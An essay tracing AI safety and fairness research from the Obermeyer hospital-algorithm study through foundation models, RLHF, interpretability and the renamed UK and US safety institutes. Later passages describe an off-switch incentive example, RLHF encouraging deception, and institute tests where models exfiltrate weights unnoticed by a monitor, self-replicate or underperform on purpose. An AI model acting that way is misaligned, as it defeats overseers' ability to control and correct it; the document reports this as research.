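A 2019 study allows the two approaches to be compared on a single product, an algorithm that helped hospitals select patients with complex needs for a program of extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues published the study, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, in *Science*. The algorithm used insurance records, but not race, to predict how much each patient's treatment would cost in the coming year. At the hospital they studied, a score above the 97th percentile automatically qualified a patient for the program. Their data covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients.

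At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. This difference arose because the algorithm treated patients with lower costs as healthier. Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses because they received less care, and the algorithm had learned this pattern correctly. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing the gap would raise the Black share of the patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

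To an accident researcher, this is a wrongly specified objective. The hospital wanted to measure need but used cost, just as the robot's designer wanted a clean office but measured the use of bleach. The cases differ because bleach becomes a bad measure when the robot starts pouring it away, whereas cost was a worse measure of need for Black patients from the start, and the hospital algorithm did nothing to manipulate it. The algorithm had the wrong objective, but there was no reward hacking. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), a review of research up to 2019, puts fairness and reward hacking in the same category, "specification", which covers how people define a system's purpose.

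An engineer who describes the problem this way needs a direct measure of health, such as the number of active chronic illnesses. The engineer then tests whether ranking patients by predicted cost puts the sickest first and, if it doesn't, trains the algorithm to predict something else. None of these steps requires knowing a patient's race, which is also the approach's weakness. Only about 12% of the patients were Black, so an average over all patients could look acceptable while hiding a serious failure for a minority.

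A fairness researcher would start by checking whether patients of different races with the same score fared equally well. The result of that test also depends on which outcomes the data cover. Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs, so an auditor with only cost records could have declared the algorithm fair. Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap in health because they had data on both race and health.

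Describing the problem as racial bias also suggests a wider range of remedies. A hospital could retrain the algorithm, but it could also ask why Black patients received $1,801 less care and try to change that. Retraining would help select the right people for the program, but it would not remove the difference in their treatment elsewhere.

Obermeyer and colleagues, who had uncovered the fault by studying racial bias, tested a change of objective as a remedy. When they trained a model to predict active chronic illnesses instead of total cost, Black patients' share of the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. They then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on data from about 3.7 million patients. In these data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Adding predictions of health to the predictions of cost reduced this excess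 by 84%, to 7,758.

### Attempts to join the two agendas

In January of the same year, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studied the future of AI at Cambridge, argued in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019) that it was a mistake to divide the debate into near-term and long-term camps. They thought the methods and institutions developed for present systems would affect how well societies coped with more powerful ones. Their comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* was only two pages long and had no supporting case as detailed as Obermeyer's. A year later, Prunkl and Whittlestone went further and split the two labels into their four dimensions.

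Other researchers looked for mistakes that different fields shared, rather than goals. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) warns researchers in AI safety, fair machine learning and human-supervised autonomy that their mathematical tools change social life as well as describe it, so they should keep checking the assumptions behind those tools. A formal definition of fairness can leave out important things, just as a robot's reward function can.

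The most detailed criticism of the accident agenda is Raji and Dobbe's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). Its newest references date from 2020, although it went online later. Raji and Dobbe compared three of the five problems with failures of real products.

Self-driving cars were the case chosen for safe exploration, and companies were improving them with data from public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could already check for inattentive operators by reviewing what they did, but rarely bothered. US accident investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". A safeguard also went unused in a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, when the driver could have taken control but relied too heavily on the car's automation.

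IBM's Watson was their example of scalable oversight. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version that would recommend cancer treatments. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so Watson learned from official guidelines and journal articles, which were often too general to help doctors. It also could not adapt when regulators approved an important new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. The center ended the project before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

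As an example of side effects, they used the Netflix Prize, which exposed customers' private viewing records in a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. They argued that a company may know about such a harm and accept it because the company gets the benefits while someone else suffers the harm. This is the strongest part of their case, because the definition of an accident leaves out harms that a company knowingly accepts. The cost-predicting algorithm's failure was an accident if a hospital bought it to find the sickest patients, but if an insurer bought it to save money, it worked as intended, even though the same patients went without help.

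Their other cases support a more limited conclusion. Uber's managers failed to supervise the operator, but the car also failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and better perception might have saved her life. Amodei and colleagues had never claimed that their methods could replace testing or careful design. Applying "exploration" to any car that collects data on public roads also loses the word's original meaning of a system trying actions to learn from them.

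Raji and Dobbe wanted researchers to derive safety problems from real failures and to let the people affected help decide what counts as safe. Dobbe was still making a similar complaint five years later in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to an international report on AI safety.

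## Foundation models and the move to studying the model itself

In August 2021, more than a hundred people at Stanford University wrote in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that AI was "undergoing a paradigm shift" toward foundation models (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021). Unlike the products Raji and Dobbe examined, these models exist before anyone has decided what they are for.

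### Emergence and homogenization

For example, Google trained BERT, which it introduced in 2018, to fill in words missing from ordinary sentences, such as "I like ___ sprouts". Nobody has to label such examples by hand, so the training text can be enormous. Other developers then trained BERT a little further on their own tasks, such as answering questions. After 2019, this was the normal way to build a language system.

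Bommasani and colleagues summed up the importance of foundation models as emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a system's behavior arises from training rather than explicit design. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2. GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a description in its prompt, an ability OpenAI had neither specifically trained for nor expected.

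Homogenization means developers of very different applications come to rely on the same methods and eventually the same model. By 2021 almost all of the best language systems were adaptations of a few models such as BERT. An improvement to one of these models could benefit every system built on it, but those systems could also inherit its faults. Bommasani and colleagues thought homogenization and emergence were a dangerous combination, because emergence left people unsure what the faults were.

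Bommasani and colleagues made an unusual claim about AI's current phase. They called foundation models "very much research prototypes", even though they noted that Google's search engine already used BERT. Texas Instruments' Rhines, by contrast, had presented expert systems as ready to leave the laboratory. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that researchers urgently needed to find out how foundation models worked and when they failed.

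### Objections to the name and the claim

Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, told Stanford's workshop on foundation models that the models were "castles in the air". In *Response on "Foundation Models"* (Malik, 2021), he explained that he found them useful but objected to any suggestion that they could be the foundation for all AI research. He thought intelligence depended on perceiving and acting in a physical world, which language models did not do. He also thought AI researchers habitually put too much into the current paradigm and missed the next big idea.

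In *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021), Marcus and Davis argued that a foundation has to be reliable. They gave GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it with the person drinking the mixture and dying. They also disputed the claim that AI had entered a new phase. They wrote that foundation models' effect on practical AI had so far been modest outside a few language applications such as translation and search, and that famous successes such as the Go program AlphaGo had used highly specialized designs.

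Critics from AI ethics raised different objections. Google had fired Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on large language models. In Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021), Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute called the new name "an attempt at erasure", because people searching for it would not find that history. The linguist Emily Bender asked whether "Don't" was a possible answer to the workshop's questions about how to develop the models. She also feared that exaggerated claims would leave no room for other kinds of research.

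Bommasani and Liang (2021), in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, replied that they had chosen "foundation" over "foundational" because a foundation can be shaky and is always unfinished. They considered "large language model" too narrow because some of the models worked with images or proteins. They also said that attention to foundation models need not displace other research, but this was a hope, and they had no evidence about where researchers would go.

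Stanford's central prediction, that many applications would come to depend on a few general models, was right. Later models also overcame several weaknesses that Marcus and Davis had listed, including poor arithmetic. The evidence on homogenization is less clear because the word has two meanings. As *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (2021) pointed out, it can mean that developers share a model or that different systems treat a person the same way, for example when several employers' programs reject the same applicant. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether sharing leads to the same treatment. Sharing training data did make outcomes more alike, but the results for sharing a foundation model were mixed and depended on how developers adapted it.

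### Testing a model before it has a use

Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the hospital algorithm only because they had health records from a hospital that used it. Testing a foundation model can be much simpler. When researchers asked GPT-3 to complete a sentence containing the word "Muslims", it produced violent language in more than 60% of cases, according to Tech Brew. They didn't need an employer or a court to cooperate, and they could have run the test before anyone built a product on the model.

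Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to make such testing routine. Since nobody could list every future use of a model, developers would measure it on a representative set of tasks and publish the results, much as manufacturers publish data sheets for metals and plastics that customers will use in many different products.

These tests have serious limits. A model's violent sentence may do no harm if an application filters it out, so Bommasani and colleagues accepted that social effects were easier to judge in a specific system with specific users. Tests can also miss abilities. GPT-3 became much better at addition when people put commas in the numbers, so a tester who left them out would have underestimated it. A failed test shows that one prompt did not work, and testers cannot try every prompt.

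Access was another problem. OpenAI let only a limited group use GPT-3 and did not release the model. Marcus and Davis complained that OpenAI had refused them proper scientific access for over a year. Google, by contrast, had released BERT, and a large research community grew around it. Hardly anyone outside industry could afford to train a model of GPT-3's size, so the move to studying models gave the companies that owned them considerable influence over what outsiders could learn.

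The same model could still interest researchers who worried about very different periods. A language model learns to predict text whether or not the text is true, so it may repeat a false medical claim today. Its training data also contain many examples of people persuading and deceiving one another. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that a model might pick up goal-directed behavior from such examples without anyone intending it. Similarly, a robot that learned from videos of people might punch its operator if the videos included boxing. They wrote that AI safety had been marginal in AI research, and called foundation models "ripe objects of study" for AI safety.

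*On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2021) argues that the foundation models report should have taken its two themes, emergence and homogenization, further. If abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, dangerous ones such as hacking or deception might too. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic had appeared with only a thirtyfold increase in size. Homogenization would then slow the response, because society would already depend on the models. Steinhardt estimates that a new capability takes between six months and five years to become common, while institutions often take years or decades to react. This is a good argument for starting early, though it relies on a few examples of harmless abilities to predict how harmful ones will appear.

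### Three research agendas from 2021

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in March 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. The paper was at the center of Gebru's dispute with Google. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, September 2021) set out four problems for machine-learning researchers, with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, December 2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, Google's sister company, and they drew on both AI ethics and AI safety.

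| Problem | Bender and colleagues | Weidinger and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and abusive text | Choose and document training data carefully | A main risk area, including worse performance for some groups | Not one of the four problems |
| Private information | Larger models leak more of their training data | Models may leak private facts or infer them | Not one of the four problems |
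| False or misleading text | Readers find meaning in text nobody stands behind | Bad medical or legal advice, loss of trust | Train models to be honest, and catch inconsistent answers |
| Deliberate misuse | Cheap propaganda for extremist recruiters | Disinformation, scams, malicious code, surveillance | Detect unfamiliar misuse, defend against cyberattacks |
| Too much trust in the system | Fluent text hides mistakes | Human-like assistants invite reliance and manipulation | Make stated confidence match accuracy |
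| Environment and economy | Weigh energy and money before building | Energy use, inequality, job quality, creative work | Not one of the four problems |
| Rare events and attacks | No separate treatment | No separate treatment | Build harsher tests and better defenses |
| Hidden functions | No separate treatment | No separate treatment | Look for planted "backdoors" and unexpected abilities |
| Pursuit of the wrong goals | No separate treatment | Leaves out risks that depend on superintelligence | Build models that safely pursue hard-to-specify human values |

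The agendas overlap most on false text, misuse and excessive trust. Bender and colleagues described how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. Weidinger and colleagues would class this as harm from false information. For Hendrycks and colleagues, it would be a case for calibration, which means that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the translations it rates as 70% certain should be correct. An officer who saw a low confidence figure might have asked an Arabic speaker before arresting him.

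Bender and colleagues differ most from Weidinger and colleagues on whether to build the models at all. Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to consider that question first, and to collect only as much training text as they could document. Filtering a huge collection afterward can also do harm. The builders of one dataset removed every web page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, which would also have removed pages by and for LGBTQ people. Weidinger and colleagues similarly warned that measures against toxic language could make a model work less well for some groups, but they proposed managing such conflicts by combining several remedies.

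Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that models would become more powerful and wanted safety research to keep up. They cited an estimate from a report for the US Defense Department that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. Bender and colleagues also wanted people to think about harm before committing to a design, but they considered not building a larger model a possible early decision. The agenda of Hendrycks and colleagues did not include that option.

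Weidinger and colleagues came closest to a middle position between studying documented harms and studying plausible future ones. They marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", so that one list could hold both. They also left out risks that depended on a specific application, which makes sense for a model with thousands of possible uses, though it would have been odd in a study of COMPAS. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from many earlier classifications, used a later version of theirs as a starting point, partly because it was among the most cited.

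The Stanford report probably did not prompt these agendas. Bender and colleagues published five months before it, and Weidinger and colleagues began their work in autumn 2020 and finished it in summer 2021. The rapid growth of language models, which all three groups discussed, more likely prompted both the report and the agendas.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A model trained to predict the next word of any document has not been trained to help the person using it. Nobody can write a formula for helpfulness, but people can often say which of two answers is more helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgments to train a model.

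Developers begin by collecting comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After thousands of such choices, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts what people prefer. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

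Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. Then e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, and *P* is 1/1.22, or about 82%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result. The training penalty is −ln of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. If the person chose A, the penalty is 0.20. If the person chose B, it is 1.70, and training will move the scores closer together.

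In the final step, policy training, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only imitates human judgment, so if the language model changes too much, it may find strange answers that score well but people would dislike, much like the robot pouring bleach down the drain. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the score, such as *β* × ln(new probability/old probability). If *β* is 0.2, an answer that has become four times as likely loses 0.28 points, so a score of 2.0 would fall to 1.72.

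RLHF began as safety research. *Concrete Problems* had asked how a system could learn from a small number of human judgments, and two of its co-authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. A backflip is easy to recognize but very hard to define in a reward function, so it was a small version of the problem of specifying human values.

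OpenAI then applied the method to language, at first to tasks such as writing summaries. In early 2022 it reported on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained partly with RLHF. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. This result gave companies a commercial reason to use a safety technique. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its paying customers and used much the same method for ChatGPT later that year. Other developers soon made RLHF a standard part of product training.

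A search of the preprint server arXiv for RLHF and closely related methods finds 25 papers from 2021, 43 from 2022, 275 from 2023 and 1,777 from 2025. The sharpest growth came after ChatGPT rather than after the Stanford report. Many of the later papers are about making products more useful or training cheaper, so the total is a better measure of the method's success than of the amount of safety research.

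RLHF also created a new danger because it trains a model to produce answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers. A rater without time to check a reference may choose a confident answer with an invented source over an honest "I don't know". Steinhardt warned in 2021 that training on human ratings would encourage deception in AI systems, while better capabilities would make it more feasible. RLHF therefore made models more pleasant to use without solving the long-term problem that had motivated it.

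### Looking inside the model

Interpretability is research on what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. Bommasani and colleagues divided it into the study of what a model can do, which training data explain its behavior, and how its internal mechanisms work. They also asked whether a foundation model is better understood as one model or many. An explanation of how GPT-3 does arithmetic would help to explain how it translates if it used the same mechanisms for both, but otherwise researchers would have to start again for each task.

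Researchers often begin with a probe, a simple program used to read a fact from the model's internal activity, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes.

In 2020 Chris Olah, another co-author of *Concrete Problems*, and colleagues traced how parts of an image-recognition network combined signs of wheels and windows to detect cars. Language models proved harder because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have tried to separate these with sparse autoencoders, which represent the neurons' activity using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In 2024 Anthropic used this method to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge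 in its model Claude. When researchers strengthened the feature, Claude brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. This was good evidence that the feature affected behavior, but it explained only a small part of what the model did.

Foundation models made this work more worthwhile because understanding a widely used model could help everyone who builds on it, while the benefit of understanding one hospital's program may be limited to that hospital. The work also suited both research communities, since the same methods might locate a stereotype or a tendency to deceive.

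An arXiv search for terms such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders" finds about 34 papers from 2020, 69 from 2021, 81 from 2022 and 657 from 2025. Interest was already rising before the Stanford report, and the slowest growth came in the year after it. Better methods and easier access to capable models probably contributed more to the growth than the report's announcement of a new paradigm.

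### The decline of work on idealized agents

While these subjects grew, researchers paid less attention to agent foundations, the mathematical work on ideal reasoning machines that MIRI had taken up in 2013. One of its best-known problems, which Nate Soares and colleagues posed and Burden and colleagues describe, is how much a machine should value being switched off.

Suppose a machine expects 10 points from finishing its task. It has a reason to stop people from pressing its off switch if being switched off is worth 2 points, and a reason to make them press it if being switched off is worth 15. Even at exactly 10, where the machine seems indifferent, it can have a reason to take a bad gamble. A gamble with a 10% chance of 20 points and a 90% chance of nothing is worth only 2 points, so the machine should refuse it. But if the machine can make people switch it off whenever the gamble fails,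 it collects 10 points in those cases. The gamble is then worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 points, and the machine will take it.

Researchers can find this flaw without a neural network, and fixing it in one network would not show that the fix works in general. This was the approach's strength, but it also made progress hard to demonstrate. Someone studying GPT-3, by contrast, could run an experiment and publish the result within months. GPT-3 also didn't look much like a machine that maximizes points. Burden and colleagues note that people do not obviously behave that way either, so it is unclear whether a human-level AI system would have to. Bommasani and colleagues thought that ideas such as corrigibility would need new theory before researchers could apply them to models trained to predict text.

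In 2024 MIRI moved its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication. It thought that alignment research of any kind, including experiments on current models, was very unlikely to succeed in time.

Defenders of agent foundations reply that current models are the wrong thing to study for the long-term problem. Soares, who then led MIRI, argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that a system's abilities might suddenly extend to many new areas where the methods that had kept it under control don't work. Testing a safeguard on a model that can't yet plan around its overseers doesn't show whether it would stop a model that can. In *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had compared the mathematical work of agent foundations to working out how an ideal cannonball could orbit the Earth. The calculation leaves out almost everything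 about real rockets, but people who can't do it aren't ready to aim a rocket at the Moon.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a well-behaved chatbot proves alignment is easy. Steinhardt's point about emergence also supports it, since abilities that appear suddenly leave little time to study them. He concluded, however, that researchers should look for early signs of danger in existing systems. The reply is weaker as a defense of studying idealized agents, because a future AI system may differ as much from a perfect maximizer as from today's language models, and researchers can't determine through mathematics alone which it will resemble more.

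## ChatGPT and the government safety institutes, 2022 to 2026

Companies, universities and private donors made almost all the decisions about how to test foundation models before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within a year, Britain and the United States had each announced a government institute to test the most advanced models. By June 2025, both governments had removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

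Each decision was accompanied by a claim about AI's current phase. In 2023 ministers and many researchers said that general-purpose AI had reached the public before anyone knew how to test it. From early 2025 ministers in both countries talked more about adopting AI, competing in it and securing it. Because the institutes worked through both periods, comparing their agendas before and after the change tests a claim's influence more directly than comparing separate groups of researchers would.

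### Two open letters and a taskforce

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories argued that AI systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks and that their makers could not understand or reliably control them. They asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They also wanted regulators, audits and public money for technical safety research. The 2015 letter had been easy to support, but this one asked companies to give something up, and no leading laboratory paused. Bender, Gebru and two of their co-authors replied with a version of the distraction argument, pointing to harms companies were already causing.

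The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, followed on May 30 with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, which made no claim about AI's current phase.

In April 2023, between the pause letter and the extinction statement, the British government announced £100 million for what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, "frontier" meaning the most capable models of the day. The letter had come out only a month earlier, which is little time to prepare a program of that size. The statement came too late to explain the sum, though it may have affected how the taskforce used it. The government first described the taskforce's job as helping the country both build and adopt safe AI, so adoption was part of the plan two years before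 it became the slogan.

### What Britain's institute set out to test

The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave ChatGPT as the reason for making the taskforce permanent. In her foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology [DSIT], 2023), she called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute's mission was accordingly to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. The foreword connects a public budget to a claim about AI's phase more directly than any of the 1980s evidence does. But ministers could try ChatGPT themselves, so it is hard to tell how much the claim influenced them and how much the product did.

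In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) told a parliamentary committee about the change on November 2, while the government was holding the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, 28 countries signed the summit's declaration, and 11 countries and the leading companies agreed to work together on safety tests. UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute* reported that the tests would take place before and after companies released their models.

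The founding paper gave the institute three functions: testing advanced AI systems, carrying out and supporting basic safety research, and sharing information among governments, companies and researchers. It would not regulate anyone, declare a model safe or take responsibility for a release. Its first tests were likely to cover four areas:

1. Dual-use capabilities, meaning whether a model could help people commit cybercrime, spread disinformation or obtain chemical or biological weapons.
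2. Societal impacts, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, loss of privacy, psychological harm and damage to democracy.
3. The safety and security of the system itself, such as how easily a determined user could break its safeguards.
4. Loss of control, for instance through a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

DSIT defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and reducing any harm from AI, including social and economic harm. This broad definition put discrimination and loss of control in the same research program.

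On top of the initial £100 million, the government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. When Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair in June 2023, the department had one AI researcher. The AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers by early 2024 and more than 30 a few months later. It also hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts.

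### A smaller institute in Washington

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute on November 1, 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit. The government put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. The department wanted it to help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to study emerging risks and known harms. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, less than a tenth of Britain's initial £100 million, although most of the companies whose models the American institute had to test were American.

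The American institute's best-known early test was narrower than this remit. In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evaluation covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards, but had no section on discrimination. Comparisons of the American institute's work before and after its renaming should therefore start from what it tested, which was already close to national security, as well as what it had promised.

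### Paris, Munich and New Delhi

France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. US vice president J.D. Vance told the delegates that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. Neither the US nor Britain signed the closing declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* quoted Britain's complaint that the text lacked "practical clarity" and said the refusal hinted that Britain would turn to unfettered innovation. But British officials had also complained that the declaration dealt too little with national security, and that complaint better predicted what they did next.

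On February 14, three days after the Paris summit ended, Donelan's Labour successor, Peter Kyle, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, presented security as a way to raise public confidence and increase the use of AI across the economy. Kyle (2025) gave further reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly been rising for 18 months.

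Donelan and Kyle both started from the fact that models were improving quickly. Donelan concluded that the government should find out what the models could do, while Kyle concluded that it should concentrate on what criminals and hostile states could do with them. The second phase claim therefore did not depend on a belief that AI had become less dangerous.

The American reasons were more openly political. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, June 3, 2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators.

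India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 under the name AI Impact Summit, with "People, Planet and Progress" as its motto. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven working themes, whereas safety had been the subject of the whole Bletchley meeting a little over two years earlier.

### The British agenda before and after

Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change". According to the same announcement, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Readers can check both statements against the institute's research agenda, which the trade association techUK (2025) described that May. The table compares the four areas from 2023 with the six in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*.

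| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Part of dual-use capabilities | "Dual-use Science", a separate area |
| Cyberattacks | Part of dual-use capabilities | A separate area with more than 80 automated tests |
| Other crime | Little detail | A separate area and a new team shared with the Home Office |
| Loss of control | One of the four areas | "Autonomous Systems", a separate area |
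| Manipulation and persuasion | Part of dual-use capabilities and societal impacts | "Human Influence", a separate area |
| Wider effects on society | Part of societal impacts | "Societal Resilience", a separate area |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of societal impacts | Not among the six areas |
| Privacy | Part of societal impacts | Not among the six areas |

The clearest growth was in work on crime. The new team built a set of requests for help with offenses such as embezzlement, gave them to a range of models and used another model to grade whether each answer gave real help. It also planned work on preventing people from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

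The AI Security Institute's work on loss of control did not shrink after the institute was renamed. The institute wrote 50 tasks to measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one, a model has to smuggle out a trained model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Some models could also underperform on purpose when testers told them to, but the institute had no evidence that models spontaneously tried to replicate or underperform. These tests cover years before and after the renaming, so they are good evidence that the work continued.

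Research on AI's social effects also continued, in a different form. The trends report covers how people use AI to research political issues and how persuasive models have become. These subjects fit a security agenda because a foreign government could exploit them. A hiring program that discriminates against women is harder to describe as a security threat unless someone has tampered with it.

Hogarth said of the change that the institute had focused on security "from the start". That is a fair description of three of the four original areas, but not of the plan for societal impacts. But DSIT had said only that the first tests would "likely" cover bias, so the two agendas are stronger evidence of a dropped intention than of dropped results.

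The institute's name no longer includes the word "safety", but its new agenda is closer than the old one to the narrow definition of AI safety that many safety researchers use.

Kyle told Onwurah that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, and cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for projects that reduce discrimination by AI systems. The competition offered up to £400,000 when it opened in October 2023. Britain's initial investment in the taskforce had been 250 times as large.

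UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, had criticized the removal of bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit. AI Now, by then an independent research institute, objected to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, arguing that security weaknesses in the most advanced models make them dangerous in military and intelligence work. Testing by defense scientists could expose such weaknesses, so the partnership alone is not evidence that Britain would use the models carelessly. AI Now's concern is stronger if the officials who judge the models also want to use them.

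### The Alignment Project

The institute's funding after its renaming suggests that "security" did not simply replace long-term safety research. Before the renaming, its main grant program offered £8.5 million for research on "systemic" safety, which meant protecting society from problems such as deepfakes and failures of AI in important services. In March 2025, a month after the renaming, the institute opened a Challenge Fund. Hogarth described alignment and human oversight as two of the key open questions in technical AI safety, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

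In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the project's purpose as research on unintended autonomous behavior and possible loss of control. Kyle's letter had allowed for such research. He cited the International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley summit had commissioned from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

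This is strong evidence that long-term alignment work continued after the institute changed its name. It is weaker evidence that the British government made that work a priority, because other governments, companies, investors and philanthropists contributed to the fund, and the £15 million was small compared with the institute's own budget.

The project also drew the opposite complaint from the one about crime and defense, that alignment takes money and attention that present harms need. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) made this complaint in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the Berlin-based group AlgorithmWatch, citing the project along with grants from OpenAI and Open Philanthropy. They also argued that people who multiply a tiny probability of extinction by an enormous number of future lives will always rank present harms second. The British case only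 partly fits their account. Bias left the agenda while alignment gained funding, but Kyle gave crime and national security as his main reasons, and neither depends on a view about future generations.

### The American center before and after

In his statement, Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would seek voluntary testing agreements with companies, help them write voluntary standards, compare American systems with foreign ones, and look for backdoors and covert foreign influence in AI from rival countries. It would also oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The list did not include discrimination or loss of control, and it no longer included the authentication of AI-generated content.

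Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the center would focus more on the potential of commercial systems but would still evaluate their safety and vulnerabilities. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of its "core mission", whereas Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the center kept its tests for weapons and cyberattacks and gained a role in competition with China. It also continued to measure slant in models' answers, but now looked for a foreign government's slant. Its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, found them less secure than American ones and more likely to repeat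 misleading Chinese government narratives.

In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A month later, Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the center's director had resigned after three months.

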